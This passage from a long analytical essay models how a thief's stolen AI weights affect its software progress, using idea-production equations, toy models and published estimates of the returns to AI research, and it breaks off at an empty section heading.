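The simplest version of this case assumes that AI models do all the research and that the thief's compute stays fixed. Full automation is still some way off. According to Anthropic figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, AI models completed 26% of the company's R&D work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. Tadepalli models the period when AI can do only some research tasks, and finds that the remaining tasks eventually limit progress, however efficient the models become. The assumption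 of full automation removes this limit, and holding compute fixed isolates the effect of better software.

### The threshold at r = 1

With AI models doing all the research, effort is compute times the software level, R = C × A. Putting this into the idea equation and dividing both sides by A gives

growth rate of A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

Doubling A doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. It also uses up the easier discoveries, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Software progress therefore speeds up as A grows if λ is larger than β, and slows down if β is larger.

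The returns to software research, r = λ/β, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The threshold is r = 1, where each doubling of software takes twice as much research as the last, but the workforce is also twice as large, so every doubling takes the same time. Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If this continues while compute and human labor stay fixed, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

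With the feedback loop, progress at constant effort slows down only if β is above λ, whereas without it progress slows down whenever β is above zero. At r = 1, the growth rate does not depend on A, and the equation becomes Romer's with compute in place of researchers.

A feedback loop can therefore exist without producing acceleration. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, illustrates this in its 2025 note *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* with an economy that reinvests a tenth of its output. If 200 units of input produce 20 units of output, the economy reinvests 2 and its inputs grow by 1%. With 400 units of input, it needs 40 units of output to keep growing at 1%. If it produces 80, growth rises to 2%. Human population growth was an accelerating loop for most of recorded history. The population took about 1,100 years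 to double from 200 million, but only about 40 years to double from 3.2 billion.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) writes the same condition differently, using r for the whole exponent on A in dA/dt, which is 1 + λ − β. Ord's r also equals 1 at the threshold, but elsewhere it generally differs from λ/β. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, Ord's r is 1.2 and λ/β is 1.4. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a broader condition for an economy in which several research fields help one another and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together overcome diminishing returns. Holding the thief's compute fixed leaves out the part of the loop from output to research in which better AI pays for more chips.

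The weakest step in the derivation is the assumption that R rises in proportion to A. The assumption is sound for improvements that let a model run on less compute, because the same chips can then run more copies. Other improvements make the model more capable instead. For these, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gets the same equation only by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gain in capability, an assumption it calls potentially questionable. Ord considers the version with only efficiency improvements a lower bound, since an AI workforce could also choose to make itself more intelligent whenever that was a better use of its time.

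### A toy model of the two outcomes

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, show both outcomes with a toy model. All progress takes the form of "papers," and every AI researcher writes one a month. Papers make the researchers cheaper to run, so each doubling of efficiency doubles the number that fit on the same hardware. There is one researcher at the start, and the first doubling takes two papers. The authors then compare a case where each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last with a case where it takes one and a half times as many:

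| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers needed, tripling each time | Months | Papers needed, rising by half each time | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

New improvements get harder to find in both cases. Progress slows down in the first because the number of papers needed grows faster than the workforce, and speeds up in the second because it grows more slowly. The toy model has no duplication, so λ is 1, and the two cases correspond to r values of about 0.6 and 1.7. In the second case, the months add up to no more than 8, so the toy model, taken literally, reaches infinite efficiency by then, though real limits would intervene first.

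Software can improve quickly even as its progress slows. Eth and Davidson consider a developer whose software takes one month to double when AI first takes over all the research. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. If r is 3, each doubling takes only 63% as long as the last, so the next four take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

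These figures also leave out duplication, which brings both cases closer to steady growth. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. At r = 0.7, this is 1.35 if λ is 1, but only 1.23 if λ is 0.7. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends only on r, but how quickly it does so also depends on λ.

An r of exactly 1 looks unlikely, since nothing in the equation pushes λ and β toward each other. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might keep progress near that point anyway, by restraining it when it seems too fast and lifting restraints when it seems too slow. They compare this to the COVID pandemic, when imposing and relaxing restrictions kept the virus's reproduction number close to 1 for long periods in some countries. A thief trying to overtake a rival would have less reason to restrain its own progress.

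### A jump along the same curve

Suppose a thief in the toy model steals software twice as good as its own, including the methods for building it. The thief already has AI models doing its research, so the theft changes only its software level. It begins with two researchers instead of one, skipping the first doubling and saving two months.

The stolen software never saves the thief more than those two months. In the slowing case, the thief reaches the level of its second doubling after 3 months instead of 5, and the level of its third after 7.5 months instead of 9.5. In the accelerating case, it reaches the same levels after 1.5 months instead of 3.5, and 2.6 months instead of 4.6.

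But the value of two months changes over time. In the slowing case, when the thief would have completed four doublings without the theft, it is only a fifth of the way through its fifth doubling with the stolen model. In the accelerating case, it has already completed nine at the same point.

The same holds for any amount of stolen progress and any value of r. Write the rule for progress as dA/dt = f(A). Ord uses a standard result for such equations, that the time needed to climb from a level A₀ to a higher level A₁ is

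t = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to A₁

If the thief jumps from A₀ to 4A₀, it skips the part of this integral between A₀ and 4A₀. That part is the same for every later level A₁, so the thief reaches each later level earlier by the same amount of time. Its path after the theft is its old path shifted earlier by that amount.

The proof requires a rule that depends only on the current software level, not on the date, so compute has to stay fixed. In the earlier example of stolen methods, where research effort grew every year, the time gained shrank from about seven and a half months to 12 days within three years. If a thief with a closed loop kept adding chips, its gain would shrink too, because it would need less and less time to make the progress that the theft let it skip.

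### What a fourfold jump is worth

Let λ = 0.7, and let the thief's software be improving at a rate of 1 a year before the theft, which means that it becomes 2.7 times as good in a year if that rate holds. The theft makes its software four times as good overnight. Setting β to 1, 0.7 or 0.5 makes r equal to 0.7, 1 or 1.4. The time gained is (4^(β−λ) − 1)/(β−λ) years, or ln 4 years when β equals λ. The table gives the ratio of the thief's software to what it would have had without the theft:

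| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time gained | 1.7 years | 1.4 years | 1.2 years |
| Ratio on the first day | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After 1 year | 3.0 | 4 | 6.1 |
| After 2 years | 2.5 | 4 | 13 |
| After 3 years | 2.2 | 4 | 104 |
| After 10 years | 1.5 | 4 | beyond the model's range |

The thief whose progress is accelerating gains the least time, because it would have made the stolen progress fastest by itself, but it still ends up with by far the largest lead. At any later date, the ratio is the factor by which the thief's software would have improved over the next 1.2, 1.4 or 1.7 years. That factor keeps rising when progress is accelerating and keeps falling when progress is slowing.

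The jump has a full level effect only at r = 1. Below that, the thief's lead fades, as the gain from stolen methods does for a thief with human researchers, but the loop makes it fade more slowly. Above 1, the growing ratio looks like a growth-rate effect. After three years, the thief's software is improving at a rate of 6.3 a year, compared with 2.5 without the theft. But without the theft, the thief would have reached 6.3 only 1.2 years later. Someone who compared growth rates on the same date would conclude that the theft had made the thief permanently faster, even though the growth rate at any given software level is the same with or without the theft.

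The figure of 104 assumes that r stays at 1.4 while the thief's software becomes about 10,200 times as good in three years. Without the theft, it would become about 98 times as good. If the equation continued to hold, software quality would become infinite after 3.8 years with the theft and 5 years without it. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen, but argues that a model of accelerating growth can still be useful if it describes a large part of the growth before something stops it. If r fell below 1 during that growth, the thief's lead would peak at that point and then shrink.

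A lead in months is therefore a poor guide to a lead in capability. Ord similarly warns that self-improving AI would widen the capability gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. Whether a theft has this effect depends on whether r is above 1, and Forethought estimates that r is around 1 for software, possibly slightly higher.

### Gaining a loop the thief did not have

So far we have assumed that the thief already used AI models to do its research. If it relied on human researchers instead, stealing a model that can automate research would also make R depend on A, which would change the rule that governs its progress.

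Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of a feedback loop by the percentage increase in the speed of progress, dA/dt, that results from a 1% increase in A. Jones's model has one loop, from past discoveries to new ones, with strength 1 − β. AI models that do research add a second loop, whose strength is λ when research is fully automated. Progress accelerates if the two strengths add up to more than 1. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, a thief with a fixed human staff has only the first loop, for a total of 0.5. If AI models instead do all the research and build better models, the second loop raises the total to 1.2.

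To separate this from the other effects of a theft, suppose that the copies initially do exactly as much research as the human staff they replace, and that the thief learns no new methods. Nothing changes on the first day, and software keeps improving at a rate of 1 a year. The table compares the thief's software with what a constant human staff would have achieved:

| Years after the theft | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
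|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | the same | the same |
| 1 | 1.2 times as good | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 | 2.1 times | 4.0 times | 16 times |
| 10 | 9.2 times | 1,100 times | beyond the model's range |

At r = 0.7, a fourfold jump left the thief's software only 1.5 times as good after ten years as it would have been without the jump. The new loop gives the thief no advantage at first, but after ten years its software is more than nine times as good as it would have been without the loop, even though progress is slowing. The time gained also keeps growing. The thief takes three and a half years to reach the level its human staff would have reached in ten, and after ten years reaches one that would have taken them a century.

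Assuming that the human staff would otherwise have stayed constant can overstate the theft's effect on growth, however. The thief might instead have kept enlarging its staff at a steady rate n. In that case, if r is below 1, those people would eventually matter more than the AI workforce. Software would end up growing at the rate λn/β, or r × n, and so would the amount of research that the thief's fixed compute could do, while the human staff would grow faster, at n. The new loop would speed up progress for a while but leave the long-run growth rate unchanged, and the lead would slowly disappear. If r is above 1, the AI workforce would outgrow the human one, and the new loop would raise the growth rate for as long as r stayed above 1.

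### What the thief needs to keep the loop going

The loop exists only if better methods lead to a better research workforce. The most direct way is to train a successor to the stolen model. According to Eth and Davidson, the main phase of training the most powerful models uses large data centers continuously for several months. A thief would need hardware on that scale, suitable data and working training code. If the thief always sets aside the same share of its chips for training, the effect is the same as having a smaller C, which lowers the growth rate but does not move the threshold.

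Other routes need less hardware. Ord lists several ways an AI could improve itself, including fine-tuning its own weights and modifying its harness, the software around a model that gives it tools and organizes its work. Eth and Davidson add better prompts and ways to produce each token with less computation. A thief with the weights can try all of these without training a model from scratch. If the changes make the copies better at research or cheaper to run, A rises and the loop continues.

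The acceleration may not last long. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model development than others, and show how this could produce a "growth spurt" that stalls. Some improvements are inherently limited. If a program uses a chip at 50% efficiency, it can become at most twice as efficient. Gains are also limited when a job has two necessary parts and AI improves only one. If each part uses half the compute, reducing one part's compute to zero only doubles overall efficiency. A thief that could make its stolen model run more efficiently but could never train a successor would face both limits. Its progress might accelerate for a few months, after which its AI workforce would again be roughly fixed in size.

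Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the feedback loop to work, so a thief could have rapidly accelerating software progress but much smaller gains in whatever else it wanted the model for.

Models available in 2026 would probably not give a thief an accelerating loop. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI capability, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to accelerate without more people or compute. They roughly estimate that the figure has been 9% since the launch of coding agents. They find that this figure has been rising, so they do not rule out an accelerating loop in the near future.

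### A loop that comes early

Many potential thieves are trying to automate their own research. If one of them would have succeeded on its own after T months, the theft only makes the new growth rule apply earlier. After those T months, the paths with and without the theft follow the same curve, again a fixed time apart.

That time is less than T because the thief's own researchers would have made some progress while it waited. Suppose they were improving its software at a rate of 0.35 a year, and the stolen model raises this to 1 a year on the first day. Suppose also that without the theft, the thief would have had an equally good model after eight months, as in the earlier example. With λ = 0.7 and a constant human staff, the thief then reaches every later level of software about 5.4 months sooner. This figure is nearly the same for all three values of r, because eight months is too short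 for the curves to diverge much.

The benefit of the theft depends heavily on r. With r = 0.7, the thief's software is 28% better after three years than it would have been without the theft, and 12% better after ten. With r = 1, the software is 57% better after three years and stays 57% better. With r = 1.4, it is 2.8 times as good after three years and 6.4 times as good after four.

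## Estimates of the returns to software research

Most published estimates of r for AI software fall between the last example's low and high values, 0.7 and 1.4, or slightly above 1.4. Most of the estimates' ranges include 1.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

When research effort grows at a steady rate n, software improves at the rate λn/β. Dividing the second rate by the first leaves λ/β, so

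r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Researchers usually measure efficiency by how much compute a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. They usually measure research effort by counting the people doing it, and sometimes add the compute those people use for experiments.

For language models, Tadepalli uses an estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, which means that efficiency grew at a rate of 0.99 a year. Staff numbers at the frontier labs have grown by about 0.86 a year since late 2022. If research effort had grown at that rate throughout, r would be 0.99/0.86, or 1.15. Each doubling of research would then make software 2.2 times as efficient, slightly more than the twofold gain (r = 1) that keeps a fully automated workforce progressing at a constant speed. If research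 effort also includes experiments, it grows at about 1.15 a year, and r drops to 0.86, which is below that threshold.

The division is exact only while software improves at a constant rate. The result is too low if progress is still speeding up, because software progress does not yet fully reflect the growth in research effort, and too high if progress is slowing down.

### From chess programs to language models

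In an early estimate, *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) put r at 0.83 for computer chess programs, with a standard error of 0.15 (a 95% interval of 0.53 to 1.12).

Eth and Davidson compared software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with the growth in the number of researchers. In image recognition, for example, the best programs of 2017 needed an eighteenth of the compute to match results from 2012, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, and their estimates of r run from about 1 to 4. They relied on efficiency because gains in capability are hard to quantify. For example, there is no obvious number for how much better ChatGPT was at conversation than the GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI built it from.

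In his own posts, Davidson describes adjusting such figures step by step. At one point his median estimate of r was about 3. He then considered that researchers had been getting more hardware every year, which let them make the easy discoveries at each new scale. They could not do this if hardware stopped growing. An OpenAI estimate that he thinks accounts for this has efficiency in image recognition doubling every 16 months, compared with 9 months in an Epoch AI estimate. Using the 16-month figure instead would reduce r from 3 to about 1.7.

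Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses a lower central value for r of 1.2, based on computer vision, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Its simulations treat equal percentage steps within that range as equally likely, which gives r a 58% chance of being above 1.

The highest central estimate for a single field is 1.89, for language models, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. It comes from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which also gives 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and an interval of 0.38 to 2.71 for a third field. Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize.

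*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* uses these results to estimate how quickly progress could accelerate once AI models do all the research. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, then after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as it was at the start. This assumes that r stays constant and that nothing else slows research.

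The λ of 1.40 is doubtful, however. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, as if they never duplicated one another's work. With r still at 1.39, lowering λ to 1 lengthens the 17 months to 23, and lowering it to 0.7 lengthens them to 32. We can learn more from historical data about whether progress would accelerate than about how soon.

### Efficiency in running models

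The estimates for AI in these studies are mostly based on the compute needed to train a model. But the number of copies a developer can run depends on how efficiently the model uses compute when it runs, called inference efficiency. Tadepalli therefore gives half the weight to an estimate of inference efficiency and half to three estimates of training efficiency. The inference estimate comes from the prices of models with public weights, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The combined growth rate is 0.92 a year, and dividing it by 0.86 gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

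To account for uncertainty in the inputs, Tadepalli drew them at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published evidence. The returns to efficiency research were above 1 in 56% of the draws. A software intelligence explosion occurred in only 49%, because in this model AI must also learn to do the remaining research tasks quickly enough. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges chosen to span a sparse and noisy literature.

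The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

| Source | Field | Estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | no single value | 1–4 |
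| Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Several of these studies share data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Tadepalli's growth rate for research effort, for example, comes partly from Ho and Whitfill.

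### The calibration for partly automated research

Comparing r with 1 makes sense only if AI models do all the research, so that doubling the quality of the software doubles research effort. While people still do much of the work, the same improvement adds less effort, so r has to be higher for progress to accelerate on its own. Cunningham and colleagues calculated their threshold of 15% per index point for this case.

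One estimate puts the returns to software research, r, at about 1, based on the assumption that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure capability, and one extra point on the index corresponds to software that is about 15% more efficient. With r at 1, progress accelerates by itself only if each 15% gain in efficiency raises research effort by at least 15%.

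The estimate of the actual gain compares two Anthropic models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 together with the coding agent Claude Code, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 9% per point, well below 15%.

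The 15% threshold depends on r. With Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models, it falls to about 8%, and a gain of 9% would be enough. But the 9% is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues doubt the fourfold figure and it covers only people's productivity. If labor has a weight of one third in research effort, a fourfold gain in productivity raises effort by about 3% per point, and r would have to be above 5 for progress to accelerate.

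They also outline a way to calculate the gain from what labs spend. The gain equals the share of research spending used to run AI researchers, multiplied by a number for how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies. Older studies imply that this number is between 0.15 and 0.3. For a 15% gain, labs would have to spend about half of their research budget on running AI researchers if the number is 0.3, and all of it if the number is 0.15. No public data exist on the actual share.

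However, moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over sixteen points may understate the value of the latest point.

### What could bias the estimates

Estimates differ most on how fast efficiency has grown. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of a factor of 3 a year for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For the whole of training, they list factors of 3.5 and 10 a year. The table shows the value of r that several measures would imply, using the two growth rates for research effort from the earlier example.

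| Measure of efficiency | Growth rate a year | r, counting staff only | r, counting experiments too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole training process, highest estimate | 2.30 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Running a model at a fixed score on science questions | 1.17 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Training a language model to a fixed performance | 0.99 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Training an image recognition model to a fixed performance | 0.92 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
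| Training gains that do not depend on scale | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The last row is low because most improvements work better on larger models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, helps much more when compute is plentiful than when it is scarce.

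Compute and research effort grew together, so a simple division attributes to researchers some gains that they could not have made or used on the hardware of ten years earlier. With fixed hardware, r would therefore be lower than the historical record suggests. It need not fall as low as 0.1, since a developer with a large fixed stock of chips could still find new methods that work at that scale.

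Estimates may also credit researchers with gains that came from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models by combining public training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Some of the gain from data came from larger collections of text and might not continue at the same pace however many AI researchers work on it. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 0.63 a year. That is slower than most of the rates in the table and implies an r of about 0.7 if only staff are counted.

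Headcount can also mismeasure effort because it depends on how the field is defined. Ho and Whitfill count the authors who publish in a field, which can leave out people in neighboring fields whose ideas contribute or include people who contribute nothing. Such errors change r only if the miscounted group grows at a different rate from the rest. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by about 23% a year, compared with well over 100% at the frontier labs. Dividing Tadepalli's 0.92 by the slower rate would give an r of 4.4 instead of 1.07. The slower rate is the better choice if the frontier labs mostly use ideas from the wider field, and the faster one is better if they produce most of their own.

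Some omissions instead bias estimates of r downward. Most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, such as better tools for the model and reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. They also treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones. If no number of ordinary researchers can replace a brilliant one, gains in capability are worth more than the efficiency figures imply.

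Better statistics would help, especially figures from the labs on how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs could also give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute and compare their progress. They acknowledge that this would be expensive and propose replacing human labor with AI labor to reduce the cost.

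### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published new evidence on the pace of progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The paper reports the perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts text, and its logarithm is known as pretraining loss. Lower values are better. OpenAI tested all the models on the same sample of its own code, which they had not seen in training.

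*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, which is 7.1 times as fast.

A feedback loop with r above 1 would make progress speed up, but progress can also speed up for other reasons. Loss falls when a developer uses more training compute, even if its software has not improved. Software progress can also accelerate when r is below 1, because under the idea equation it speeds up whenever r times the growth rate of research effort exceeds the current growth rate of software. Suppose r is 0.7 and research effort grows at a rate of 0.86 a year, so software improves at a rate of 0.6. If the lab then expands its effort at a rate of 2 a year, the rate of software progress climbs toward 1.4 and stays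 there only as long as effort keeps growing that fast.

OpenAI's research effort may well have jumped in this way. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the company reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Much of that increase came from reassigning chips, and a lab eventually runs out of chips to reassign. An acceleration would be evidence that r is above 1 only if it continued while people and compute stayed fixed, or if it was too large for their growth to explain.

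The sudden break may also have a more ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on METR's analysis, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once, using compute it had not been able to exploit before. The timing fits, since OpenAI's president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. Stored-up research alone probably would not explain improvement at seven times the old rate, but combined with a large increase in training compute, it might. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to know that it is true.

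Loss also misses part of the progress that matters for r. Kaplan (2026) adds Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and notes that loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Software was therefore improving quickly while loss was falling slowly, so the sevenfold figure probably exaggerates how much software progress as a whole has accelerated.

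Capability scores show a smaller change. In November 2026, nostalgebraist compared the two labs on the Epoch Capabilities Index in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each lab's progress was close to a straight line before and after its rate doubled. A single increase in the rate at each lab could mean that both adopted the same new method, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, at different times. A loop with r well above 1 should instead make the line curve steadily upward, although a loop that had only just formed might not yet be visible in such sparse data.

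### What the estimates mean for a thief

The earlier example of a fourfold jump shows how much the remaining uncertainty matters. As before, AI models do all the thief's research on fixed compute, λ is 0.7, and before the theft, software was improving at a rate of 1 a year.

| r | Source of this value | Thief's software after one year, compared with no theft |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Low end of Tadepalli's interval | 2.5 times as good |
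| 0.83 | Computer chess | 3.4 times |
| 1.07 | Tadepalli's central estimate | 4.3 times |
| 1.89 | Ho and Whitfill, language models | 11 times |
| 2.52 | High end of Tadepalli's interval | 31 times |

The time gained varies much less, from about a year and a half if r is 0.83 to a little over a year if r is 1.89. Someone estimating the damage from a theft can therefore be fairly confident about how many months it saves the thief, but much less confident about how large a capability lead those months will produce. If r is close to 1, as Tadepalli's central estimate suggests, the jump has roughly a level effect for the first year or two, and it would take much longer to see whether the lead was growing or shrinking.

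All these values of r come from leading labs or whole research fields, and a thief's r could differ. The historical estimates come from years when compute grew rapidly. A thief whose hardware stays fixed would probably have a lower r, and one with little hardware might have a lower r still. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that pretraining efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If research effort grew equally fast at both scales, r at small scale would be less than half of r at the frontier.

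A thief behind the frontier can also improve its software by copying published methods. The software might then improve quickly relative to the growth in the thief's own research effort, and dividing the first growth rate by the second would give a high r. But much of that progress would come from other people's research, and it would slow once the thief had caught up. A lasting acceleration depends on the r for discoveries that the thief has to make itself.

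The 9% gain per index point is even more specific to one company, since it reflects how Anthropic's staff use AI. A thief with few skilled researchers might rely on AI for more of its research, so an improvement in the model would raise its total research effort by a larger percentage. If the model could do the work of the missing researchers, the thief's feedback loop could be stronger than Anthropic's even while its research remained slower.

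## Research tasks the stolen model cannot do

The feedback loop described so far relies on AI models doing all of the thief's research. A model stolen in 2026 could do only some of it, and people would have to do the rest. The effect of the theft would then depend on how much work remains for people and whether the thief can build models that take over that work too.

### A ceiling set by human work

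Tadepalli treats AI research as a large number of tasks. AI models can do a share α of them, and only people can do the others. (This α is not capital's share of income in Solow's model.) Suppose the thief has L human researchers, and its copies of the stolen model do as much work as X researchers, but only on the tasks AI models can do.

The tasks are complements, so extra work on one only partly makes up for a shortage of work on another. Ten times as much code is of limited use if nobody has time to decide which experiments to run. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. At σ = 0, no replacement is possible, and the scarcest kind of work determines how fast research proceeds. Tadepalli uses a main value of 0.61, taken from an Epoch AI model of automation, and a range from 0 to 0.83.

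If the thief assigns its people and copies to the tasks where they help most, its research effort is

R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

as long as α is below X/(L + X). Above that point, R is simply L + X. Adding copies raises X, which shrinks the first term in the brackets because its exponent on X is negative. With unlimited copies, that term disappears and research effort approaches a ceiling of

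L(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

The ceiling is easiest to understand at σ = 0, where it equals L/(1−α). If AI does 90% of the tasks, people can concentrate on the other 10% and get through them ten times as fast, but no faster. A reader of Kwa's post on Anthropic's coding gains worked out the same limit for programmers. If they spend half their time on things other than coding, and those things are a strict bottleneck, faster coding can at most double their output. At σ = 0.61, plentiful AI work makes up for some of the shortage of human work, so the ceiling is higher:

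| Share of tasks AI can do (α) | Research effort if copies do 4 times the work of the staff | If copies do 100 times the work | With unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.9 L | 2.1 L | 2.2 L |
| 50% | 3.4 L | 5.5 L | 5.9 L |
| 90% | 5 L | 68 L | 370 L |

If the stolen model can do half the tasks, a huge data center helps the thief little, because a model doing 100 times the work of the thief's staff already brings it close to the ceiling. If the model can do 90% of the tasks, more chips are still very useful. The ceiling is also much less certain in that case, ranging from 10 L to about 760,000 L across Tadepalli's range for σ.

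### Why the thief's own researchers matter

If α stays fixed, the theft has only a level effect. The ceiling on the thief's research effort is a multiple of L, so a stolen model can multiply that effort but can't make it grow faster than the thief's staff in the long run. The earlier formula, ln(m)/n, gives the maximum time gained. With a staff growing at n = 0.5 a year, the maximum is about 1.5 years of normal progress if α is 26%, 3.6 years if it is 50% and 12 years if it is 90%. Making copies cheaper to run doesn't raise these limits, because the ceiling already assumes an unlimited number of copies.

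Having few researchers limits how much work a thief can do with the stolen model. At α = 50%, an organization with 100 researchers and unlimited copies could do the work of about 590 people, which is less than 1,000 researchers could do without AI. Clymer and colleagues' warning that attackers could build more powerful systems without first assembling a skilled workforce therefore applies mainly to models that can do nearly every research task. At α = 90%, the same 100 researchers could in principle do the work of 37,000, but only with an enormous number of copies.

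Human work also weakens the feedback loop. In this model, making the copies 1% more efficient raises research effort by at most α percent. With fixed compute and staff, progress can therefore accelerate only if α is above 1/r. That threshold is 93% for Tadepalli's central estimate of r, 1.07, and 53% for Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models, 1.89.

Even above that threshold, the acceleration is temporary if α doesn't rise. Suppose α is 90%, λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, so r is 1.4. Progress speeds up only while the copies' work grows from 2.5 times to about 67 times that of the human staff. By the end of this period, software is improving 27% faster than at the start. After that, progress slows because humans must still do the remaining tasks.

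### The efficiency and capability conditions

To escape the ceiling, the thief has to raise α. Tadepalli makes both the efficiency of AI researchers and the range of tasks they can do depend on the level of technology, A, and uses two numbers to describe how strongly:

- η is the percentage increase in AI research work per unit of compute when A rises by 1%.
- μ is the percentage decrease in the share of tasks that only people can do when A rises by 1%.

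Progress then keeps accelerating with a fixed staff and fixed compute only if two conditions hold:

λη > β (efficiency)

λμ > (1−σ)β (capability)

If A is the amount of AI research work that a unit of compute yields, η is 1 and the efficiency condition becomes the familiar r > 1. The capability condition requires the human ceiling to rise fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of new ideas. With λ = 0.7, β = 0.5 and σ = 0.61, μ must be above about 0.28, which means that each doubling of the software level must automate at least 18% of the tasks that still need people.

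Acceleration can therefore last without full automation. In Tadepalli's equations, α never reaches 100%, but people can keep concentrating on the remaining tasks, as long as the set of those tasks shrinks fast enough.

A thief could meet the capability condition but not the efficiency one if it taught its copies to do almost every research task without making them any cheaper to run. Total effort still couldn't exceed L + X, so the thief would spread the same AI workforce over more tasks, and its progress would slow as it does with any fixed research effort.

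Capability progress looks like the smaller obstacle for leading developers. It was fast enough in 85% of Tadepalli's simulations, compared with 56% for efficiency. Those figures apply to developers that keep training new models, but μ is close to zero for a thief that can only run the stolen weights.

The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, which probably makes it too optimistic. It may be too pessimistic about an AI with better research judgment than any human, because it counts better judgment only as a gain in efficiency on tasks that AI can already do. Tadepalli also considers the model unsuitable for studying fully automated research.

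### Growth spurts

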